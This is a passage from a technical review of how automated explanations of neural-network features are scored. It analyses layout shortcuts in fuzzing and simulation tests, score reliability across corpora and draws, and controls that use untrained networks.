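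In fuzzing, the scorer can use the same cue by checking which tokens are marked. In positive excerpts, the software marks the strongly active tokens, which almost always include the center. For negative excerpts, it resets the random seed each time, so it marks the same positions in every one. According to Chen's reconstruction, those positions almost never include the center. The rule "yes if the center is marked" beats both main scorers, Gemini (0.864) and Llama (0.812).

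This result depends on the inferred seed. If the marks on the negatives were instead placed at random, 3.6 marks on 17 tokens would include the center token about one time in five. Chen calculated that the rule would then score 0.880 and beat the stored scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically significant majority.

### Marks that give the negatives away

The count rule does not have this weakness, because it depends only on how many tokens are marked. In a positive excerpt, the software marks tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. In a negative excerpt, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in the average positive excerpt, rounded up. Weakly active tokens count toward the second number but not the first, so negatives average 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. All the negatives for a given latent have the same number of marks, so a rule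 that labels an excerpt negative whenever it has that number is right almost every time.

Neuronpedia's newer runs, on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere. This makes the center rule nearly useless but doesn't affect the count rule, since negatives have 19.9 marks on average and positives have 9.2. The Gemma sample is small, with 27 runs on 12 latents.

Chen also built test items with the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software. It no longer centers the excerpts by default, but it marks position 24 of the 32-token window in every negative and in only 4.3% of positives. Answering "yes" whenever position 24 is unmarked therefore gives a balanced accuracy of (0.957 + 1)/2, or about 0.978. Chen also noticed that the code draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the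 50 test examples for every latent.

In general, the best score that any rule can get from the marks alone is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + TV).$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between positives and negatives in how often their marks fit some description. The description "position 24 is unmarked" fits 95.7% of positives and no negatives, so TV is at least 0.957. If marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is 0 and no rule based only on the marks can beat guessing. A test can also avoid the problem by showing no marks. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, does this in its detection test, though it still centers its excerpts.

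### The order of the texts

In OpenAI's simulation test, the cue is instead the order of the texts. In the published files for the top-and-random version, the five most strongly activating texts come first. Chen tested 400 neurons from this release and found that predicting 1 throughout the first five texts and 0 throughout the rest beat GPT-4's simulator on 287 of them.

This works because a correlation over all tokens combines two skills, telling active texts from inactive ones and finding the active tokens within a text. Chen separates them with an identity:

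$$r = \underbrace{\eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b}_{\text{between texts}} + \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}}_{\text{within texts}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within texts, calculated after subtracting each text's average from both the activations and the predictions, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' average activations and their average predictions. η measures how much of the variation in the true activations lies between texts. It is 0 if all texts have the same average and 1 if activations never vary within a text. $\hat\eta$ is the same measure for the predictions.

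A prediction that is constant within each text has $\hat\eta = 1$. The within-text term then disappears, and the score is just the between-text term, $r_b\eta$, which can't exceed η. In the last section's example of a simulator that predicts 1 throughout the top texts, η² is 1/3 and the score equals η, which is about 0.58.

Averaged over the 400 neurons, η was 0.288. Someone who knew only the average activation of each text would therefore score well above GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts, so it cannot have used it. But a simulator can still predict the differences between texts by recognizing the topic of the top texts, without identifying which tokens matter.

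This complicates comparisons between scorers. Chen ran the same neurons and explanations through Jev, a commercial decision model. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) explains that such a model receives a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 more than GPT-4. The between-text term contributed 0.027 of this lead and the within-text term only 0.010. Jev's rank correlation was lower than GPT-4's (0.074 against 0.083). So Jev is mostly better at judging which texts a neuron responds to, and only slightly better at locating the response within a text.

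### Do scorers take the shortcut?

Even if the data allows a shortcut, a scorer might not use it. A language model given an explanation and some marked excerpts has no obvious way to learn that a mark in the middle means "yes", because nobody tells it which of its answers were right.

The most direct evidence comes from items where the center rule gives the wrong answer. For each of three scorers, Chen found only eleven positives without a mark at the center and five negatives with one among the first 50 latents. The scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of the positives and rejected all five negatives, so they mostly judged these items correctly. With so few items, this can't rule out a weak influence of the center mark on the scorers. It is less clear whether scorers use the count cue. They did somewhat better on latents where the count rule did better (rank correlations of about 0.3), but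 this might be because both the scorers and the rule do well on latents that fire sharply.

The cues could distort comparisons between latents even if no scorer used them, by favoring latents whose activity is concentrated on a single token. Chen tested this with a decision rule fixed in advance. Jev scored 49 latents twice, once on Neuronpedia's centered excerpts and once on new excerpts without the position cue. If the centered layout determined the ranking of latents, Jev's scores on the centered excerpts should follow the center rule's scores more closely than they follow Jev's scores on the new excerpts.

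Instead, the rank correlation was higher with Jev's scores on the new excerpts (0.732) than with the center rule's scores (0.512), though the uncertainty interval for the difference just includes zero. The preregistered verdict was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown."

I don't find this very reassuring, because the test could detect only a large distortion. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it did not reliably detect harm until the layout had a weight of 0.7. It also covered only one scorer and one SAE. Still, there is no evidence so far that the published rankings of latents are wrong. The scores themselves did fall, however. Jev averaged 0.478 on the centered excerpts and 0.331 on the new ones, with a lower score for 44 of the 49 latents. Not all of this drop is due to the position cue, because the new excerpts were also longer and included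 a larger share of random text.

A scorer trained on such items, unlike an untrained one, learns which answers were right. Chen trained a small text encoder on the stored excerpts of 360 latents to predict which tokens each latent fires on, then tested it on 100 other latents. The encoder scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. On the new excerpts, the version with explanations lost 63% of its score, compared with 31% for Jev.

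Layout does not account for all of the 83%, because the model without explanations still saw the text and could have learned that some kinds of words activate latents more often than others. But the result does show how little the explanations needed to contribute. Shuffling the explanations cut the full model's score to 31% of its normal level, which on its own would suggest that the model depended heavily on them. The two results are compatible because a model that has learned to rely on explanations will make mistakes when given a false one, even if it could have done nearly as well without any. A drop after shuffling therefore shows that a scorer uses the explanation, but not that the test requires one.

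### What the scorer expects before it reads

A scorer can rely on its own expectations about the text as well as on the layout of the test. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied these expectations in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using a related task in which a language model, the simulator, uses an explanation to predict a text classifier's outputs. The classifier had got half of the test items right and half wrong, so a simulator that ignored the explanation and always gave the true answer would score 0.5.

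On several datasets, simulators given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) without any information about the classifier. Presumably the same texts were hard for both the simulators and the classifier. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4.

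One classifier used biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", and another with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The average score was 0.712 for both. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where the simulator was less able to predict the answer without one.

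The obvious fix, hiding the class names behind labels like "Class_1", created a new shortcut. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, and it outscored every real method because the simulator could use it to work out which hidden label was which. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning step, so larger ones may behave differently.

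Without an explanation, a scorer can give a sensible answer to "Is this person a dentist?" but not to "Does latent 4,071 fire here?", so predicting a latent's activity probably leaves less room for this kind of guessing. Even so, the scorer may predict that names and technical terms activate a latent more often than "of" does, and it will often be right.

### How the values are read out

The score also depends on how researchers turn a model's output into a number. In OpenAI's simulation method, the simulated activation is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each. Rescaling all the simulated activations doesn't change their correlation with the true ones, but a nonlinear change can. If the true activations are 0, 1 and 2, predictions of 0, 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1 with them, while predictions of 0, 1 and 4 have a correlation of only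 0.96. A simulator whose predictions are too low or too high in the middle of the scale therefore loses points even if it ranks every token correctly.

The wording of the question can change the score considerably. Jev's average score fell from 0.497 to 0.335 when Chen identified a token only by its position in the text, without repeating it, even though the explanations and texts were the same. The best number of answer levels depended on the data. Two levels did no worse than ten on passages made by joining Neuronpedia's excerpts, but did worse on OpenAI's neurons.

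*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that decision models tend to follow an option's name when its definition suggests a different meaning. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found the effect to be at least as strong in an ordinary language model that scores the same options. The effect disappeared in a decision model when the researchers changed how the options were written into the input. In an explanation test, a scorer might go by what "yes" or "7" usually means and ignore the definition in the instructions.

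Scorers also differ in whether they can do the task at all. Chen tried two open decision models on the simulation test. They scored 0.012 and 0.000 on OpenAI's neurons, which was not clearly better than their scores with shuffled explanations. A low score from such a model can't be used to judge the neuron or the explanation.

### Simulators trained for the job

Training a simulator on real activations reduces the compute it needs and raises its scores. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this to describe all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a copy of that model to predict a neuron's activation at every token of a text, given the text and a description of the neuron. An explainer model wrote many candidate descriptions for each neuron, and they used the simulator to pick the best one.

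The researchers trained the simulator in two stages because it had to learn from accurate descriptions, which they couldn't pick out without a good simulator. They first trained a simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions. They then used it to find the best candidate for each of 2,000 new neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

The candidate descriptions for one neuron show that a trained simulator can respond strongly to a description's content. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description listing the word fragments "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron and simulator were the same for both, so the difference must come from the wording.

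The level of the scores is harder to interpret because it depends on the simulator. For 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator, and descriptions by a human expert averaged 0.55. With an untrained Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator, the same descriptions averaged 0.38 and 0.34. Changing the simulator made about four times as much difference as replacing the human descriptions with automatic ones. The automatic descriptions scored higher with both simulators, perhaps partly because the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the human made about three.

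Choi and colleagues warned that a trained simulator can learn patterns people cannot interpret and may then favor descriptions that are less useful to humans. Their simulator had learned from descriptions by an explainer similar to the one it was judging, so they repeated the comparison with an untrained model.

A later study that used this type of simulator may show the same problem. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) trained language models to describe SAE latents directly from their vectors, using Neuronpedia's explanations as the correct answers. The best model's descriptions scored 0.456 on the simulator, while Neuronpedia's own explanations scored 0.433. The model may have learned what good explanations have in common and made fewer odd mistakes than its source. Or its descriptions may have been in a more typical style, which was easier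 for the simulator to use because it was also trained on Neuronpedia's explanations. The scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Better tests

The simplest safeguard is to shuffle the explanations and score each unit with another unit's. Any score that remains comes from the layout, the text or the scorer's expectations. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applied this kind of control to a test in which a language model wrote passages to fit a unit's description, and the score was how often those passages strongly activated the unit. Passages written for a different unit still strongly activated neurons and random directions 36% to 66% of the time, because those units were active on almost any text. For SAE latents the figure was 2% to 4%. *SAE-Audit* therefore based its main score on whether a unit responds more to its own passages than to those written for other units.

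Another remedy is to build excerpts without the position cue. Chen did this by cutting new 64-token windows from ordinary web text with the peak at a random position. For each latent, Chen used five activating windows of this kind and five random ones. The center rule then scored 0.003, and even the best single position for all latents, picked after the fact, scored only 0.015. Making the existing excerpts longer did not remove the cue. When Chen joined four of Neuronpedia's excerpts into one passage, the peaks moved to the centers of the four pieces, and a rule based on those positions scored 0.496, compared with Jev's 0.476.

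Building new excerpts means recomputing the activations, which is easy to get wrong. The SAE had been trained on texts that begin with a special start token. When Chen left this token out, most of the SAE's activity fell on the first real word of each excerpt, and the correlation with Neuronpedia's activations was only 0.082, compared with 0.978 when the token was included.

On the clean windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Of this 0.331, 0.285 came from the within-text term, so Jev was mainly finding the right tokens and not just the right texts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one. Both scorers therefore use the explanation, and an ordinary open model can pass this check.

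A stricter baseline uses the true activations to pick the best position for each latent, then predicts activity only there. It scores 0.171. Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 latents, while Jev beat it on 38. With only ten windows per latent, the peaks will sometimes line up by chance, and picking the position afterwards exploits that. No real scorer could do this, but the baseline shows how high a score can get on a small test without any understanding of the latent. Chen did not run any current closed language model on these windows, so it is unclear how much better the best available scorers would do.

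Fuzzing could be fixed by giving the negatives the same kind of marks as the positives. For each negative, one could pick a random positive excerpt of the same length for the same latent and copy the positions of its marks. By the bound above, no rule based only on the marks would then have an expected score above 0.5. Chen derived this method but did not build or score a test that uses it. A scorer could still guess from the type of word marked, for example by saying "yes" whenever the marks fall on names and not on "the", so the test would still need a shuffled-explanation control.

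Chen also recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation next to every explanation score, along with the within-text part of any simulation score. On the stored GPT-2 fuzzing items, one such rule scores 0.979. Even a perfect scorer could beat it by only 0.021, so a test like this cannot show that an explanation is good.

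## How far scores depend on the text sample and the settings

Even if the layout of a test contains no clues to the answer, the score depends on which texts researchers use. Using different texts can also change the explanation.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, two years before OpenAI automated the process. They used BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that activated it most strongly in several bodies of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.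 Someone who had read the top sentences from only one of these sources could have written a confident explanation that failed on the other two.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora. Random directions in BERT's vector space looked as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore not evidence that the neuron was a special unit.

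### How one unit can seem to have several meanings

A neuron's activation measures how far a sentence's vector extends in one direction. Suppose vectors have only two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and the activation is *x* + *y*. If Quora's questions about songs lie near (6, 0) and its other questions near (2, 0), the questions about songs have the highest activations. In Wikipedia, sentences about battles have the highest activations if they lie near (0, 6) and the other sentences near (0, 2). Both groups have an activation of about 6, but their vectors are far apart and they have nothing else in common.

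A simple classifier could identify the source corpus of most sentences from BERT's vectors alone, so the corpora occupy different regions. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the outermost sentences in any region tend to share a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Some of their annotators found far more patterns than others.

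They also tested whether any directions keep their meaning across corpora. They sorted each corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once, so some directions do have a general meaning, but most of the trends held in only one or a few corpora.

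SAE latents can have the same problem as BERT's neurons, even though latents are mostly inactive and the neurons have a value for every sentence. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a latent in Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, that looks much like neuron 221. Its explanation was about headings and titles on the Pile (a large mixed collection), physical descriptions on C4 (web pages), attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. The simulation scores were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82. They present this latent as an example of stability because its score changes little. However, the four explanations have no obvious concept in common, so a latent's score can stay similar even when its meaning changes from one dataset to another.

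*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeatedly resampling the texts, explaining the neuron again each time, and reporting how often each concept comes up. This shows how much an explanation depends on which texts happen to be sampled. But every resample comes from the same collection, so the check could miss a second meaning that appears only in other texts.

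### Whether a latent keeps its score

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when one part of the pipeline changes. They scored between about 160 and 270 latents per experiment, from one SAE on Pythia-160M and one on Apertus-8B. They varied four things:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the draw, meaning which ten texts they picked at random from a latent's 100 most strongly activating ones (five draws)
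- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases).

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The scores included simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a latent most strongly are also the ones that express the concept in the explanation.

Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

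$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the lasting differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score from one run to the next. Suppose the latents' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each latent's score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it is 0.2. An ICC near zero means that a latent's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Estimates can also be slightly negative. By the convention the researchers follow, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

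The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

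Simulation scores change little when an explanation is reworded but can change a lot when the test texts change. For one Pythia latent, two draws of texts led to the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", which scored 0.25 in one draw and 0.73 in the other. The explanation barely changed over all five draws, yet the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the difference must come mainly from the test texts. Similar explanations from two runs therefore don't show that the score is reliable.

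The high ICC values for wording may partly reflect the choice of test texts. Every version of an explanation was scored on the same texts, so a latent with easy texts had an advantage every time, and the ICC counts that advantage as a lasting difference between latents. A value of 0.86 shows that the scorer responds more to meaning than to phrasing, but not that 86% of the variation comes from the latents themselves.

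Lists of the most interpretable latents are also unstable. On Pythia, the top ten latents by simulation score from one text sample had, on average, about 0.3 latents in common with the top ten from another, slightly fewer than two random lists would. Top-ten lists from two different wordings had about seven in common.

### Other reasons for a low ICC

A low ICC can also mean that the latents barely differ, which is a serious concern for detection. Each latent had at most ten activating texts and ten others, so one yes-or-no answer moved the score by at least 0.05. The standard deviation of the Pythia scores within a draw was only 0.05 to 0.06. Most latents were therefore within an answer or two of each other, and the test was too coarse to rank them.

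Fuzzing has a similar problem. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in these experiments, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.76 for a trained SAE. The scores here contained little real signal that could repeat, so the low ICCs may be due more to this version of the test than to fuzzing in general.

Simulation scores differed widely between latents within a draw, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, but the differences did not persist across draws. Part of the reason may be that the test was small. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the score as a correlation over tokens, but the instructions they print call for only one number per text from the simulator. A correlation over a few texts is very noisy. With 20 texts and a true correlation of 0.2, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.22. Simulation over hundreds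 of tokens, as OpenAI ran it, might be more reliable.

The negative values may also be misleading. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) warn in *Intraclass correlation* that the type of ICC used here for draws is misleading when some draws give systematically higher scores than others. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. However, agreement between draws remains low after correcting for these shifts. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the corrected ICC is roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, assuming that every latent had a score in every draw.

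Low values across corpora may simply reflect specialization, since a latent for legal language may behave differently on court documents and on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that reliability is poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. This would make specialization an unlikely cause. They add that the top-ten lists for simulation overlap only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict, but their appendix gives 0.68 as the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, so the figure doesn't clearly isolate the Pile and C4.

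The draws are better evidence because they all come from the Pile, so specialization cannot explain why simulation scores fail to repeat across them. Changing the corpus also changes the sample of texts, so at least some of the same noise must affect comparisons between corpora. Real specialization may add to the differences between corpora, and the comparison probably understates how much, because it includes only latents that fire in all four corpora (190 of 258 on Pythia).

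### Pipeline against architecture

If changing the texts affects scores this much, it could hide differences between SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues split the variation in scores by cause and conclude that pipeline choices together account for more of it than architecture does, for every score on both models. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% of the variation to the draw of texts alone and less than 7% to architecture. A table in their appendix gives 50% and 2% instead, which supports the same conclusion.

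This comparison is somewhat biased against architecture, though. The latents of two SAEs don't correspond to one another, so the effect of architecture can be measured only as a difference between averages. The shares for draw and corpus, by contrast, appear to include the noise in individual latents' scores, which is much larger.

The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws but only from 0.60 to 0.76 across three architectures, so the draw still mattered far more than the architecture. The average detection score ranged from 0.61 to 0.63 across draws, 0.66 to 0.68 across architectures, and 0.66 to 0.69 across corpora, so architecture mattered about as much as the draw and somewhat less than the corpus. Two papers that test similar SAEs on different corpora could therefore easily report a difference unrelated to the SAEs.

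### Repeating the test on one dictionary

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found better repeatability in average scores. He ran SAEBench's explanation test, which covers 1,000 randomly chosen latents, five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with a new random seed each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the score.

This gives a threshold for comparing two SAEs that have each been through the test once. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one score. Because the estimate of 0.004 rests on only five runs, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 and not the usual 1.96:

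$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.004 \approx 0.016.$$

Korznikov and colleagues report a score of 0.90 for trained dictionaries and 0.88 for partly random ones. This gap is only just large enough to treat as a real difference, since a smaller one could easily be due to chance.

A test with little noise on one SAE may still be unable to tell SAEs apart. Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs and scored them repeatedly during training. The spread between the SAEs' average explanation scores was 1.8 times the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. When a score's ratio is 2 or less, he calls choosing between SAEs based on one checkpoint "roughly a coin flip."

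That seems too harsh for a ratio of 1.8. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, one checkpoint would put a random pair of such SAEs in the right order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(1.8)}{\pi} \approx 0.84.$$

But each of these SAEs had only one training run, so some of the spread between them may itself be luck.

Similar SAEs were harder to tell apart by their explanation scores. Chanin compared four versions of one design that differed in a single setting, and trained each version three times. Differences between versions accounted for only 16% of the variation in scores, while the training seed accounted for 11% and fluctuations between checkpoints for 72%. In simulations of pure noise, the share due to version exceeded 10% only about 2% of the time, which is weak evidence of a real difference, but the best-scoring version was not the same in all three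 training runs.

Some damage to an SAE doesn't affect its explanation score. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, which the explanation score doesn't use, that score stayed at 0.790. On a test that edits facts in the model through the latents, the SAE's score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

### Stable averages, unstable latents

The two studies mostly agree once one separates averages from single scores. If a run covers *N* latents, the variance of its average score is approximately

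$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{single}}}{N}.$$

The second term comes from variation that affects each latent independently, and it shrinks as *N* grows. With 1,000 latents, the standard deviation from this variation is about 32 times smaller than for one latent. Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 for the average therefore corresponds to about 0.13 for a single randomly chosen latent. In a smaller run with 200 latents, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010, close to the 0.009 that the formula predicts.

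Some of that 0.13 reflects real differences between latents, but much of it may be chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the default SAEBench setup tests each latent on just 14 texts. If the scorer is right 84% of the time, a score from 14 texts has a chance error of up to about 0.10. A latent that scores 0.93 may therefore be no easier to explain than one that scores 0.79.

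The first term, $\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$, covers anything that raises or lowers the scores of all latents together, and adding latents doesn't reduce it. It was large in the simulation scores that van der Ben and colleagues report. With 239 latents, independent noise should change the average by only about 0.02, but the average varied by more than 0.6 across draws. The averages also rose and fell in nearly the same pattern on Pythia and Apertus. A random seed shared by all latents might explain this, if it picked texts from the same positions in every latent's ranking. Averages are thus stable for detection and for SAEBench's test, but not for every explanation score.

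To compare two dictionaries, researchers should use the same corpus, explainer, scorer and instructions for both, so that the effects of these choices on the scores largely cancel out. About a thousand latents per dictionary is enough to detect a score difference of about 0.02. Comparing two methods of training dictionaries also requires several training runs of each, because which method scores higher can change with the training seed.

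Picking one latent to trust is harder. Take a Pythia latent whose detection score is 0.10 above average. With an ICC of 0.18 across draws, its expected advantage in a new draw is only 0.18 × 0.10, or about 0.02, because latents with high scores are partly lucky ones. Averaging over *m* draws helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, predicts by how much:

$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\times\text{ICC}}.$$

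Starting from 0.18, it takes five draws to reach 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben and colleagues recommend, and fourteen to reach 0.75. That would be a lot of work for a whole dictionary but manageable for the few latents someone plans to study. The texts should also come from more than one corpus, since more draws from Quora would only have confirmed that neuron 221 was about songs.

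## Scores for features of untrained networks

Averaging over a thousand latents can make an explanation score repeatable, but the score could still reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. A random-network control tests for this. Bricken and colleagues ran one in 2023, and the random network scored higher than the trained one.

### A transformer with shuffled weights

Their trained network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and their main SAE had 4,096 latents. To make the random version, they shuffled the entries within each of the trained network's weight matrices. This kept the same numbers but randomized their arrangement, which is where any learning would be. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations.

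Claude 2 wrote an explanation of each latent from 49 short excerpts, which were drawn from the whole range of the latent's activations. It then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations in 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between these 540 predictions and the actual activations. Twenty of the 60 excerpts showed the latent's strongest tokens in other contexts. These excerpts work as near-miss negatives, which most later tests lack. If the latent depended on context, an explanation that ignored context would score lower on them.

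Even so, the shuffled network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's, because their scores formed two clusters. The high cluster consisted of single-token latents, which fired on "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the top of its range. The shuffled network had more of these latents than the trained one, and they were purer, often firing on the same token even at their weakest. Such latents are easy to explain, and the near-miss excerpts don't make it harder, because the latents fire on their token in every context.

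The other cluster contained latents that fired on seemingly arbitrary bits of computer code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. These latents scored about as badly as ordinary polysemantic neurons. Among latents that were not single-token, those from the trained network scored higher. The random network had the higher overall median only because it had more of the easy single-token latents.

The trained network also scored higher on two other tests, but both partly measured whether latents have a sensible effect on the network's output, which a random network's latents can't have. In one, a person rated latents on a 14-point scale that included points for such an effect. In the other, Claude read an explanation and guessed which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained network's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50%, the same as guessing,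 for the shuffled network's latents. A latent's effect on the output of a shuffled network is random, so no explanation could have done better. These tests show that the trained network's latents have meaningful effects, but they provide little evidence about whether its activation patterns are easier to explain.

Claude sometimes failed to separate its explanation from its reasoning, so the scorer also received the reasoning, which could name specific words. Bricken and colleagues found that this happened for 15% of the shuffled network's latents and 13% of the trained network's, and that it made no significant difference to the scores.

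They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. Their evidence is the gap among the harder latents, since the median score suggests the opposite. Their network had only one layer, so they couldn't test what happens at greater depth. Many random layers might scramble the tokens so thoroughly that no latent could pick out a single word.

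### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their paper first appeared in January 2025, and a revised version followed at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | Original random weights, before training | Original random values |
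| Re-randomized | New random values | New random values |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | New random values | Trained |
| Random-embedding control | Trained | New random noise at every token |

In the re-randomized versions, each matrix's new weights come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This keeps the weights at about their trained size, unlike those in the step-0 version. The version with trained embeddings keeps a little of what the model learned, since words with related meanings may still start out with related vectors.

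In the control, the network can't identify two occurrences of "trainers" as the same word, so Heap and colleagues expected explanation scores to be no better than chance.

They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream and 32 latents active at a time. For Pythia-6.9B, this gives 262,144 latents per layer. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and then acted as the scorer in a fuzzing test, which was measured by AUROC.

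In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar scores at every depth, all far above the control's. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. AUROC rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs grow, which makes classification easier.

The paper plots these results as curves, but it also gives exact scores for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from every fourth layer. The table shows the average AUROC of these latents. With so few latents, an average over one half of the network could easily be off by 0.04.

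| Version | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Random-embedding control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The trained network's features score higher than those of the random networks in the early layers but lower in the late layers. The drop is probably not due to sampling chance, since Heap and colleagues see the same decline in the later layers of the trained Pythia-6.9B in their full results. Scores generally fell with depth in Pythia-410M but did not decline overall in Pythia-1B.

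In these examples, 10 of the 16 trained latents (63%) scored above 0.8, compared with 37 of the 48 latents from the three random networks (77%). The ratio from the section on scoring is therefore 0.63/0.77, or about 0.8. This means a score above 0.8 is no evidence that a latent came from a trained network and, if anything, is very slight evidence that it didn't. None of the 16 control latents scored above 0.57.

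Measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either. On some of them, the re-randomized networks were closer to the trained network than the step-0 network was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing preserves the size of the weights. One common measure is the share of the network's predictive ability that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activations. This measure makes sense only for the trained network, because a random network has no predictive ability to preserve.

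### How far the result depends on the SAE

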